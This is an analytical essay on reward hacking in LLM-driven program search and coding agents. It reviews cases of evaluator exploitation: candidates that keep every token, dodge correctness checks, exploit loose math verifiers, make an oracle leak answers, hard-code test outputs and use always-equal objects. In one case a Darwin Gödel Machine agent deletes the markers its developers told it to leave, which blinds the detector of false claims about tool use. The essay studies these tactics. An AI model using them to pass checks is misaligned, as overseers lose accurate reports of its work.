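The other case looks even more like understanding. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The population's copying speed rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's inputs. When Ofria made the test inputs look like normal ones, the programs evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. If a language model had written these programs, many readers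 would take the behaviour as proof of deception.

A bigger test shrinks the excess score that comes from luck, but not the excess that comes from a flaw. If one flawed candidate joins the 1,000 prompts and its exploit earns 100 percent, it beats the luckiest unflawed prompt by about 20 points on a 200-question test. On a 5,000-question test, luck adds only 2 points, but the flawed candidate still scores 30 points too high, and the search picks it every time. Fresh tests do expose some flaws, such as the one behind the one-pass bubble sort, so the drop on private tests that Pelleriti and colleagues found in some evolved contest programs is consistent with both luck and an accidental flaw.

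El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a theoretical version of this contrast. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that the damage depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Depending on the tail, pushing the measure too far may be merely useless for the goal or may harm it, and long tails favour harm. Averages over many test questions have thin tails. A flaw in the metric adds a rare, very large error. This isn't strictly a long tail when scores are capped at 100 percent, but it has much the same effect on a search that keeps the highest score.

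### Exploits with several parts

Some exploits need several changes, none of which helps without the others. For example, a sorting program might cheat by opening the file of expected outputs, finding the entry that matches its input, and returning the stored answer. If each change independently has a 1 percent chance of appearing in any new candidate, and the score stays the same until all three are present, then about one candidate in a million has the complete exploit, and 1,500 candidates have about a 0.15 percent chance of producing it.

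The search needs far fewer candidates if each change earns some credit and the archive keeps it. Each step then takes about 100 candidates, or 300 in all if the steps must come in a fixed order, and fewer than 200 in all if they can come in any order. Hard-coding the test answers one by one is an exploit of this kind, because each added answer passes another test. The partial credit that Google recommends to AlphaEvolve customers helps such a program as much as it helps a legitimate one. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* also warns that when a score adds up several sub-scores, the search may find the one that is easiest to raise and ignore the rest.

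There is good experimental evidence that rewarded steps matter. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment on small self-copying programs that earned extra running time for performing logical operations. The hardest operation, which tests whether two inputs are equal, needs at least five uses of the basic instruction in the right arrangement. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the simpler operations also earned rewards. When any one or two of the simpler operations went unrewarded, it still evolved in 34 percent of populations. But the paper concludes that complex functions evolved from simpler ones only if selection favoured the simpler ones too.

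The same experiment shows why 0.15 percent is too low for many real searches. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, the operation appeared at step 111 of the line of descent. Of those steps, 48 had no effect on fitness and 18 were harmful. One of the harmful steps came immediately before the success, and reversing it removed the operation. Useless parts can therefore accumulate if something keeps the programs that carry them. OpenEvolve's grid may do so, because a child with an idle extra function is longer than its parent and can land in an empty cell and stay there until another change puts the function to use. A search that keeps only the top scorer would discard such a child unless its score was the highest so far. However, the digital organisms had many thousands of generations, far more than most program searches get.

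With those allowances, an exploit that has many parts and earns no reward until all of them are in place is good evidence that the inner model contributed something that random edits could not. Whether it is also evidence that the model understood the evaluator depends on how the model writes code, because a model doesn't add each part independently with a 1 percent chance. Programmers often save results in a file and look them up before computing anything, and a model that has read a lot of such code may write the code that opens the file, looks up the result and returns it all together. Suppose the model opens a file in 1 percent of candidates and then adds each of the other two parts half the time. The complete exploit then appears in 0.25 percent of candidates, and 1,500 candidates have a 98 percent chance of containing it. Selection would still be blind in this case, but the model would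 propose the complete exploit far more often than independent edits would.

An experimenter can separate habit from targeting by giving the same model the same task with two evaluators, only one of which has the flaw, and letting it read the code of the one it gets. The exploit should appear equally often in both conditions if it comes from habit, and more often with the flawed evaluator if the model is targeting the flaw. The experimenter has to count every proposal and keep earlier winners out of the prompts. The comparison can still mislead if, for example, the flaw is a readable answer file, because a model that loads any file it sees will write the exploit more often in the flawed condition without having thought about the scoring.

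Figures for how often models write exploits unprompted are scarce. EA Crux Project's *Reward Hacking*, a secondary source, reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found some form of reward hacking in 1 to 2 percent of task attempts by OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It also reports that METR found reward hacking in every attempt at one task. If the 1 to 2 percent rate carried over to a program search, 1,500 candidates would include about 15 to 30 exploits before any selection. The 100 percent rate on one task is hard to explain as a fixed habit, though the task could have triggered a habit that other tasks usually don't.

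### Which Goodhart effects need no understanding

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a metric can break the metric's connection to the goal. It describes a "regulator" who selects on the metric. Here, the regulator is the owner of the search.

What happened to the 1,000 prompts is a statistical effect called regressional Goodhart. If the metric equals the goal plus noise, selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, says it seems the easiest form of Goodhart to beat: "just use Bayes!" Both can be right, because Bayesian methods correct the estimate of the winner's quality but leave the metric noisy.

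In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes candidates into a region where the metric no longer tracks the goal. The overflow in Feldt's landing simulator is an example, because the force calculation worked for ordinary forces but overflowed for very large ones. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) gives a recent example from a system that uses language models to design solvers for logic puzzles. One scoring rule estimated how much computation a solver would need on puzzles with 2,000 variables by extending the trend from smaller ones. It ranked one design second because the design's trend on small puzzles was almost perfectly regular, although nobody had tested it on more than 320 variables. A design that had solved puzzles with 1,810 variables came sixth. A ranking that combined 42 scoring rules put the design that this rule had ranked second in 172nd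 place.

Blind selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects, because both need only selection pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary selection as a form of it.

Causal Goodhart involves an action that breaks the connection between the metric and the goal. Metric manipulation is the most direct version, as when a teacher changes students' grades. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the action to the regulator, so the category fits program search loosely, but a candidate program can act on its surroundings when it runs. The GenProg candidate that deleted the files of correct outputs manipulated the metric without any understanding. In preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues' language-model agents also "cheated" by modifying the evaluation scripts. The two incidents have the same causal structure, but only the language models could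 have known what the files they changed were for.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has its own goals and knows which metric the regulator will use. Targeted exploitation belongs here, with the inner model as the agent. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, objected that this category is about agents while regressional and extremal Goodhart are statistical, though its author largely came to accept the mismatch. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, an adversarial agent works by worsening regressional effects, creating extremal ones or intervening causally. The mismatch matters in program search because a finished exploit can show which of these mechanisms it uses, but the same code could come from an adversary or an accident.

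## Exploits reported from running systems

When an exploit's code could have come from either an accident or a plan, it helps to look at what the inner model could have known about the evaluator. In the published cases, this ranges from little more than a score and a task description to an explicit instruction about code the evaluator relied on.

### CacheCraft and the missing slice

The best-documented case comes from CacheCraft, a system Poudel and colleagues built to evolve rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory. The model stores numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads, and for a long prompt these can take up as much memory as the model itself. Each candidate rule scores the tokens for importance and returns the positions of those to keep. The evaluator then tests how well the model answers questions about the text with only those tokens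 in memory.

The inner model was a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5 35B. Its prompt contained a description of its role and objective, the parent program and a few earlier programs. Poudel and colleagues do not list the evaluator's code among the contents. The line that picked the tokens was

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

The first part rearranges all the positions so that the *k* most important come last. The slice, `[-k:]`, then keeps only those *k*. In two of four runs, the winning candidate no longer had the slice, so it returned every position and the language model kept its whole memory. The evaluator did not count the tokens. On a test that required an 88 percent cut, both candidates scored 95.6, against 95.7 for a model with no compression.

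Poudel and colleagues found that match suspicious, so they checked which tokens the two programs kept and then found the cause in the code. They changed the evaluator to reject any candidate that doesn't return exactly *k* different positions within the text. With the slice restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. CacheCraft's best rule scored 84.6 on the same test, and the best existing method scored 70.6. So one exploit had hidden a fairly good rule, and the other had hidden a rule worse than every method in the comparison. A program that keeps everything gets the same score however bad its importance scores are, so the search stops selecting for good ones.

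The repair may be incomplete. Some CacheCraft rules keep tokens in blocks of 20, so the number they keep can't match the budget exactly. For these rules, the evaluator checks only that the kept positions are valid and distinct, that there is at least one, and that every text in a batch keeps the same number. As described, this check would still accept a block rule that kept every token.

The same exploit appeared in a longer run of 1,500 iterations, with the model's reasoning mode switched off. At iteration 1,073, the best program scored 90.7, within about half a point of CacheCraft's best rule at that compression level. At iteration 1,264, a program without the slice scored 95.6 and replaced it. This time, comments in the seed program marked the selection code as outside the editable region, and the written rules for the run already required the number of kept tokens to match the budget.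 But the evaluator didn't enforce the count, and OpenEvolve, which ran the search, applied edits both inside and outside the marked region.

The inner model probably did not know that the code was off limits. In their post-mortem, Poudel and colleagues write that OpenEvolve's default prompt asked for improvements to the program and never mentioned the markers. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that the prompt included an instruction to modify the marked region. The post-mortem is more specific, since it names the template file, and if it is right, the model's only hint was the comments in the code. In the same run, the model also cut a data structure in locked code from 22 fields to 5. That edit has no obvious benefit for the score, which suggests that the model edited locked code without any particular purpose.

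Blind selection fits this case best. Leaving out a slice is an ordinary programming mistake, and the model could not see that the evaluator didn't count tokens. A model deliberately trying to keep every token could more easily have changed the condition on an existing line, which returned every position when the budget was at least as large as the text. All three winning programs instead left out the same slice.

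### A crude estimate of the proposal rate

The four shorter runs and the long one provide enough data for a rough estimate of the proposal rate. The temperature in the table controls how random the model's word choices are.

| Run | Iterations | Temperature | Missing slice in the winning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 0.7 | Not reported |
| Second | 500 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Third, first version | 500 | 1.2 | Not reported |
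| Third, second version | 500 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Long run | 1,500 | 0.5 | Yes, at iteration 1,264 |

The exploit was found three times in 3,500 iterations, or about once per 1,200 candidates. At that rate, the rare-event formula gives a 35 percent chance of finding it in a run of 500 candidates and a 72 percent chance in a run of 1,500. The observed pattern is therefore consistent with a rare mistake, but the test is weak because the rate comes from the same runs.

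The estimate rests on only three events, so even if the candidates were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.0002 and 0.0025. Differences in temperature and other settings between runs also weaken the estimate, as does the random seed shared by the four shorter runs.

The denominator is uncertain too. Poudel and colleagues describe four more runs of 500 iterations without mentioning an exploit, and including them lowers the rate to about 0.0005. In one of these runs the best candidate scored only 6.2, so a program that kept everything would easily have beaten it if the model had written one and the evaluator had accepted it. But if the evaluator already counted tokens by then, it would have rejected such a program, and the run can't be used to estimate how often the model wrote one.

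Once a run's archive contains the exploit, later prompts can include it, so new copies no longer show how often the model would write it unprompted. Excluding the iterations after the first find would raise the estimate to between 0.0009 and 0.0013, depending on when the two shorter runs found the exploit, which the paper doesn't report.

The most serious fault is that the numerator counts survivors instead of proposals. A program that dropped the slice and crashed would not appear in the reported scores. In the long run, only about 12 percent of proposals passed the evaluator's stages and entered the archive. If the missing slice was as common among the failures as among the survivors, the true rate among proposals could be about eight times higher, or nearly one in 140.

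Even one in 140 is far below the rate one would expect of a model that had worked out the flaw and aimed at it. Such a model should usually find the exploit early, but the long run took more than 1,200 iterations to find it. The scores alone can't rule out that the model understood the flaw on rare occasions.

### Would a reasoning model have respected the boundary?

Poudel and colleagues advise others to use a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in text before it answers, where they can afford it. They expect such a model to be more likely to stay within a boundary that the software doesn't enforce, but they didn't test this.

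They report no exploits from the five runs that led to their own best rule, all of which used the same model with reasoning switched on. But these runs had at most 100 iterations each. At a rate of 0.0009, 500 iterations would produce no exploit about 65 percent of the time, so the lack of reported exploits is very little evidence that the reasoning model's rate is lower. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 3,500 iterations without an exploit.

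That experiment would take less time than a full CacheCraft run, because most of the run is spent on the benchmark, and counting missing slices doesn't require one. An experimenter would only have to collect proposals and check how many positions each program returns. Poudel and colleagues report about 30 seconds per proposal, so 3,500 would take a little over a day, though a reasoning model would be slower. The experimenter should also vary whether the prompt states the boundary, because a model can't follow a rule it hasn't been given.

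It isn't clear whether using a reasoning model would help. It would probably drop the slice by accident less often, but it might also infer that no compression rule can be expected to beat keeping everything, and then search for a way to keep everything. Reasoning models do exploit evaluators in other settings, as METR reportedly found with o3. The advice from Poudel and colleagues is therefore plausible for accidents but much less so for deliberate exploits. Their other proposal, having OpenEvolve reject edits outside the marked region, would be more reliable.

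### Weak checks on fast code

Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, announced in February 2025, used language models to write programs for graphics chips and an evolutionary search to keep the fast ones. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Outside users ran some of the published programs, and one reported that an advertised program was about three times slower than the standard version. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a weakness in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let programs avoid the check for correct results. The company said it had made the evaluator more robust.

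The inner models in this system knew the task and received correctness and speed results, but the search can exploit a weakness of this kind without the models knowing about it. If the memory where a program should write its answer still holds the correct answer from an earlier step, a program that writes nothing will pass the check, and it will be very fast because it does no work. A language model that writes thousands of graphics programs will produce some that fail to write their output. The search would find those programs on its own, much as GenProg found that deleting the file of correct answers produced perfect scores.

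The case is a warning that a company can miss exploits in its own system, since people outside the company found the problem. Speedups that large over well-tuned standard code should have raised the same suspicion as CacheCraft's 95.6.

### Mathematical verifiers

AlphaEvolve's mathematical work provides a wider range of cases. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the mathematician Terence Tao and three other researchers report results on 67 problems and describe what they call a "cheating phenomenon". The information available to the inner model about the evaluator varied by problem.

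In one case, AlphaEvolve worked on a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover an *n* × *n* grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The prompt asked for a method that works for every *n*, but the evaluator scored only grids where *n* was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares and unreliable for other sizes. This is a mild exploit, since the score rose without the general solution that the prompt asked for. It is also a good example of blind selection, because the programs specialized in perfect squares even though the prompt didn't reveal that only those sizes were scored. Some of the winning programs reached the right answer but showed no sign of the principle behind it.

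More often the verifier's checks were too loose. Many mathematical problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive at every point. A computer can check only finitely many points, so a function that dips below zero only between them will pass. Tao wrote in a November 2025 blog post, *math discovery at scale*, that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating" such weaknesses in the verification code.

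His example is Paul Erdős's problem of whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve had to look for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The first verifier treated nearly equal distances as equal, so a false counterexample could pass by bunching vertices so closely together that their distances from any far vertex were almost the same.

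The researchers changed the score to prevent this. They scaled every polygon to the same overall width and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. If the shortest side is a thousandth of the width, this multiplies the error by a million, so bunching no longer helps. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, which was already known to be possible, but none with four.

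Other problems needed similar protection. For a question about how many infinitely long cylinders can all touch one another, the evaluator required the contacts to lie inside a bounded cube, since AlphaEvolve could otherwise exploit rounding errors with nearly parallel cylinders. In a problem about points in the plane, the evaluator gave a score of minus infinity if two points were too close or three were nearly in a line. The paper presents these as precautions and doesn't report that AlphaEvolve had exploited the weaknesses first.

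Some precautions also rule out valid solutions. To count exactly how often points lie on lines, the researchers restricted the points to a grid of whole numbers, but some arrangements can't exist on such a grid. For a three-dimensional version of the problem of moving a sofa around a corner, they counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, compared with their estimate of 1.84 for the same shape. The second precaution seems better because it doesn't exclude any shape in advance, though it loses a little accuracy.

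### A second search inside the candidate

In most of these problems, each AlphaEvolve candidate was a search program rather than a single construction, such as a polygon or a set of points. The program had a time limit, such as 100 seconds, could try millions of constructions, and was scored on the best one it found. This suggests that the exploits came from the search rather than the inner model, although Tao's phrase about "locating" exploits makes the model sound responsible.

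So an outer search chose among programs, and each program ran its own numerical search against the same verifier. If one construction in 100 million wrongly passes the verifier, a thousand programs that each try a million constructions will almost certainly find one. An optimizer that moves points in small steps may find one much sooner, because bunching the points together can improve the score at each step.

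In such a case, the inner model may have written a legitimate search program. The numerical search inside the candidate then finds the degenerate polygon because it optimizes only the score. The proposal rate, which counts the candidates that the inner model writes, badly understates how many chances this kind of exploit has to occur. Because the numerical search finds the exploit, swapping in a better inner model might change little unless that model writes stronger numerical searches, which could find more exploits even if the model understands the verifier no better.

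Reading the candidate programs could show where the exploit came from. If a program deliberately places points at almost identical coordinates, the inner model wrote the exploit, but if the program starts from a random polygon and improves it, the numerical search produced the exploit. The paper doesn't report this check.

### Evaluators that contain a language model

Tao and his colleagues also tried two problems in which the evolved programs could call a language model while they ran. In the first, a program had to guess a hidden mathematical function. A correct guess earned 1,000 units of play money. Checking the function's value at a point cost 1 unit, and each question to an "oracle", a language model that knew the function, cost 10. The oracle had instructions to answer only simple questions and never reveal the function completely.

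At first the evolved programs asked a language model, the oracle, whether the hidden function was periodic or a polynomial. They then passed all the answers to a second language model and asked it to write code to find the exact formula. Because each program faced about a hundred hidden functions and asked several questions about each, the researchers could afford only a very cheap oracle. When questions were phrased in certain ways, the oracle sometimes repeated the formula in its reply, for example by remarking that it was easy to decide whether 1/(x+6) was periodic. The best programs ended up optimizing how quickly they could get the oracle to repeat the formula.

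The first leak could easily have been an accident, although the researchers write that AlphaEvolve "figured out" how to ask. The example leak came in answer to an innocent question about periodicity. The evolved programs already forwarded every reply to the second model, so any phrasing that happened to trigger a leak would have raised the score at once. An inner model that saw the successful phrasing in its prompt could then have imitated it or understood it. This looks like the mixed case in which an accident introduces the exploit and the model spreads it by reading earlier winners. Rainbow Teaming's oddly worded prompts seem to have begun the same way.

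To fix this, the researchers limited the oracle to "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the cheap oracle often answered wrongly, especially for complicated functions. The final programs did better than programs that couldn't call a language model, but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

The second problem, a logic puzzle, gives the clearest evidence in the paper that the inner model can work out what is wrong with an evaluator. The puzzle had three guards and three doors, with prizes of $0, $100 and $110 behind the doors. One guard always lies, one always tells the truth, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements.

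AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. It averaged only $83 because the cheap models playing the guards misinterpreted questions of the form "if I asked you X, would you say yes?" The inner model's recorded reasoning attributed the low score to this misinterpretation and described the logic as sound. The model then tried simpler and more explicit wordings, which raised the average to $93 and then $94.

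Rewording the question took the same skill that targeted exploitation requires. The inner model distinguished the task from the scorer, attributed the low score to a weakness in the scorer, and wrote candidates to suit that weakness. This was hardly cheating, since the strategy had already solved the puzzle and the new wording helped a weak model follow the question. The result was harmless because a guard who understands the question gives the right answer. An inner model that can make this diagnosis could probably also make it where the easiest way to raise the score is to confuse the judge.

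### Programs that contain part of their evaluator

Sometimes the inner model can change the scoring code as well as read it, because that code is part of the program it edits. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, built such a system around the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. An entry has to reach a loss of 3.28, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts held-back text. Between June 2024 and August 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to just under three minutes.

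A modified version of OpenEvolve optimized the whole training program. The inner model saw the parent program, other programs and detailed measurements of speed and loss, and could change any part of the code. The score was the average time per training step multiplied by the final loss. In the longest run, o3 wrote about 900 programs, and the best one finished in 172.7 seconds, compared with the previous record of 175.2 seconds.

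Jin and colleagues report that programs gamed the score by changing "core scientific logic". The training program computes its own loss, so a program can replace the loss function with one that returns smaller numbers. If it returned zero, the product would be zero and the score perfect, regardless of how long training took or what the model learned. To prevent this, the evaluator inserts its own loss function when the program runs, whatever the program contains. It also fixes the training and validation data, and the masks that control which words the model can see, because without the right mask the language model could see the word it is supposed to predict.

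They acknowledge that the fix also blocks real improvements to the loss function, and suggest checking in future whether a new function is equivalent to the old one.

This inner model knew enough to target the evaluator, but that doesn't show that it did. Engineers often change the loss function for legitimate reasons, such as making training focus on difficult words. A candidate program that tries this might mistakenly use the new function for validation as well as training. The reported loss would then fall because the program measures something else, and the archive would keep the program. Jin and colleagues don't give an example of an altered loss function, say how many programs altered it, or explain how they noticed. A function that returned zero would be strong evidence of targeting, while a variant familiar from the research literature would be weak evidence.

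Besides o3, the experiments also used GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for 50 iterations of ten programs each. All four models can edit the loss function, so reporting how often each one did so would have shown whether some do it much more than others under the same conditions.

The score has another weakness that the inserted loss function doesn't remove. A program that trains 10 percent faster and ends with a 5 percent worse loss gets a better product, although it may fail the speedrun by missing the target loss of 3.28. Jin and colleagues separately track which programs reach the target, so this can't produce a false record, but it can still steer the search towards fast programs that don't qualify.

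### An instruction that didn't hold

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Sakana AI's system in which an agent rewrites its own scaffolding, agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when they hadn't. The developers set the system the goal of reducing these false claims. The evaluator detected them using markers that appeared in the log when an agent really used a tool, and the developers directly instructed the model inside the agent not to change the markers.

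One agent removed the markers anyway. The detector then had nothing to compare the agent's claims against and reported success, although the false claims remained. The developers could trace the change because the system records every version and its changes.

Among the published cases, this one best fits targeted exploitation. The model had been told that the markers existed and that it shouldn't touch them, and its change disabled exactly the part that measured its failure. The instruction rules out ignorance, the most likely innocent explanation in CacheCraft, but it also showed the model where the metric was vulnerable. A model tidying up code may also delete odd-looking log entries as clutter, and language models sometimes overlook instructions, so a single deletion is less conclusive than it looks. The case for targeting would be strong if several agents had independently removed the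 markers when the goal was to reduce false claims, and agents with other goals had left them alone.

### The limits of case reports

None of these cases includes a comparison run in which the inner model knew either more or less about the evaluator. The reports describe what happened once, under the settings the developers chose.

Some of that comparison is possible after a run if the developers kept the prompts. Along with their 121 recorded runs, Pelleriti and colleagues released EvoReplay, a tool that can resend the prompt behind any candidate to the same model or a different one several times and score the new programs. They used ten repeats for each candidate they examined. Ten repeats would help distinguish an exploit the model writes often from one it writes rarely. If the model writes the exploit half the time from that prompt, at least one repeat will almost certainly contain it,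 whereas at a rate of one in 1,200, fewer than 1 in 100 sets of ten will.

If replaying the prompt for the CacheCraft program at iteration 1,264 rarely reproduced the omission, that would point to a slip, whereas a high rate would mean that something in the prompt encouraged it, perhaps an earlier program with the same flaw. Replaying the prompt with a reasoning model would also begin to test Poudel and colleagues' advice.

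Exploits aren't easy to find even in a full archive. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort every edit into nine types, such as bug fixes, efficiency improvements and changes to numerical settings. None of the types is for exploits, so a dropped slice might count as a simplification. They also found that about 30 percent of the lines added during a search were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. An exploit that appears twice in a run may therefore be one exploit that the search deleted and later restored, and counting it twice would inflate the proposal rate.

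Selective reporting is a separate problem. Developers tend to notice an exploit when the score is implausibly high, and less extreme exploits can pass as progress. CacheCraft's best rule, for example, scored 84.5 when it kept 12 percent of the tokens and 94.0 when it kept 25 percent. A program that was recorded as keeping 12 percent but actually kept 25 would have gained almost ten points and looked like a breakthrough in compression, while still scoring below the 95.8 that a full memory earned in that comparison. A check on the number of tokens would catch it, but Poudel and colleagues only made that check strict after they found a much more obvious exploit.

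Published exploits are also a biased sample. Strange exploits are more likely to be described in detail than dull ones, which may get a line in an appendix or no mention at all. Exploits also go unreported in systems whose developers never looked for them. Even if every published case were classified correctly, the cases couldn't show what share of all exploits are accidental.

The reports are least reliable about cause, because they often describe a mechanism without evidence for it. Poudel and colleagues write of edits that "intentionally" change locked code, yet their account of the missing slice reads like a mistake. The AlphaEvolve researchers use the same kind of language for the oracle and the guards, but they report reasoning only for the guards, so only that claim has a record to support it.

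## Experiments that remove the search or change the model

Studies with other aims include some of the comparison runs missing from the case reports. Several groups have measured how often a language model games its tests when no outer search collects and selects its attempts. Others have run one model under several search methods, or several models under one method. Each study provides part of the two-by-two comparison, but none varies both the search and the model and counts exploits, as the full comparison requires.

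### Coding agents working alone

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a setting that made cheating easy. An agent had ten minutes to work in a folder that held the problem, a solution template, at least 70 percent of the test cases with their expected answers, and the script that ran them. The agent could read, run and edit every file.

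The agents seldom cheated on the 145 problems whose tests agreed with the problem statement. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded test answers on one problem, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard-coded none but altered a test file once. On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the statement. In one of these, any pair of numbers with a certain property is a correct answer. For the smallest input, every pair of the form (A, 1) qualifies, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. That is 9 of 27 attempts, compared with 4 of 435 on the other 145 problems.

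A program that returns 20250126 almost certainly got that number from the tests, so exploits of this kind are unlikely to be accidental. It is less clear that the agents did anything wrong. When a test contradicts the problem statement, a programmer may reasonably decide that the test shows what the customer wants, and Gabor and colleagues call the right behaviour debatable.

Claude Code also submitted solutions labeled heuristic on 30 of the 145 ordinary problems. One of these tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for all larger ones. In a code comment, Claude Code justified this by writing that most test cases with large inputs "likely have answer 0". Finished programs rarely contain such direct evidence that the model took the evaluator into account. Three of the heuristics also passed the hidden tests, because the test cases for those problems were badly distributed.

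### Tests that no correct program can pass

An agent in EvilGenie could usually solve the problem instead of cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed that option by using a language model to change the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written description. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results from the same code. Any program that passes has violated the description, so the pass rate is the exploit rate and nobody has to judge which programs cheated. Each version has 103 contest problems and 349 tasks that involve fixing real bugs in open-source software. The models could read and edit the tests, but were instructed in the prompt not to modify any and to stop and report flawed ones.

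GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off bug-fixing tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off contest problems.

Some of the code leaves little doubt that the model was targeting the tests. One test required a single value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 replaced the value with a new kind of object that counts as equal to any string, and explained in a comment that this was "to satisfy tests expecting flexible equality". The slice that the inner model left out in CacheCraft could have been an ordinary programming mistake, but nobody would write an object like this by accident.

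These rates depend on both the model and its situation, and small changes to the situation can change them a lot. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5's rate was 92 percent with a loose prompt and 1 percent with a strict one that included an instruction to stop if the tests were flawed. Performance on the original tasks did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the prompts. In a program search, the model is usually prompted for a higher score with no mention of flawed tests, which is closer to the loose prompt.

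Zhong and colleagues also let the models end a task and flag it for a human. On the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 percent to 9 and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49 percent to 12. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. A typical outer search doesn't give the model this option, since it prompts the model for another program every turn.

The two benchmarks seem to disagree about whether better models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues ran seven models in one standard scaffold and found no clear trend over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, they found that cheating fell as ability rose, but they could not rule out that the cheating had only moved to harder tasks.

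The designs may explain the difference. A stronger model in EvilGenie can solve more of the problems, so it has less reason to cheat, but on an impossible task extra skill can only help it cheat. Consistent with this, models in ImpossibleBench cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy, presumably because they understood the code better.

Early in a long program search, there are probably many legitimate ways to raise the score. When progress stalls near the limit of what is possible, an exploit may be the only way left to raise it.

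### Cheating without a planted opportunity

Both benchmarks deliberately give models a chance to cheat. In late 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, described cheating in ordinary agent evaluations. Its account lists cases that other evaluators found and gives no rates of its own. Scale AI, for example, found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, the site that hosts many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent.

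NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood. This definition is sensible for deciding whether to trust a score, but the resulting count includes both accidental and deliberate violations, so it can't show whether the search process or the model is responsible.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a stricter criterion in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*. They audited 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks, with a language model as judge. A run counts as misleading only if the benchmark made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent reads a hidden answer file and then ignores it, the run doesn't count. In one task, an agent had to find a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any list of a given length. The task description mentioned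 a published network known to be the best possible, and the agent submitted it and received full marks. The audit classed the score as misleading because the agent had looked up the answer instead of searching for it, though the agent could easily have thought that looking it up was the task.

The audit found shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0 percent of the runs on the Frontier Science benchmark and 66.7 percent of the tasks on the AutoLab benchmark. Where Shao and colleagues could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, which is full marks on the sorting task. This is the same kind of counterfactual comparison as in the two-by-two, but here the shortcut is the part that changes.

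METR's June 2026 estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was counted. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR did not consider these figures robust, and they don't show how often the model cheats on a single attempt.

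### From a rate per task to a proposal rate

The benchmarks report the share of tasks on which a model cheated, which can be very different from its proposal rate on any one task. GPT-5's 2.9 percent on the one-off contest problems is 3 tasks out of 103. If every task carried the same 2.9 percent risk on every attempt, a search that tried 100 candidates per task would find an exploit on about 95 percent of the tasks. But if GPT-5 always cheats on the same three tasks and never on the others, the search would find exploits only on those three, however long it ran.

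In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues let models submit up to ten times, with feedback on the tests that failed. This raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting bug-fixing tasks from 33 percent with a single submission to 38 percent. If each submission had independently had a 33 percent chance of cheating, ten submissions would have produced a rate of 98 percent. So a model that doesn't cheat at first on a task seems mostly not to cheat later either.

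That comparison is crude because the average mixes models that cheat often with models that rarely do. The agents could also run the tests before submitting, so even a single submission came after some trial and error. Still, exploits of this kind are more like a fixed response to a situation than a rare mistake such as CacheCraft's missing slice.

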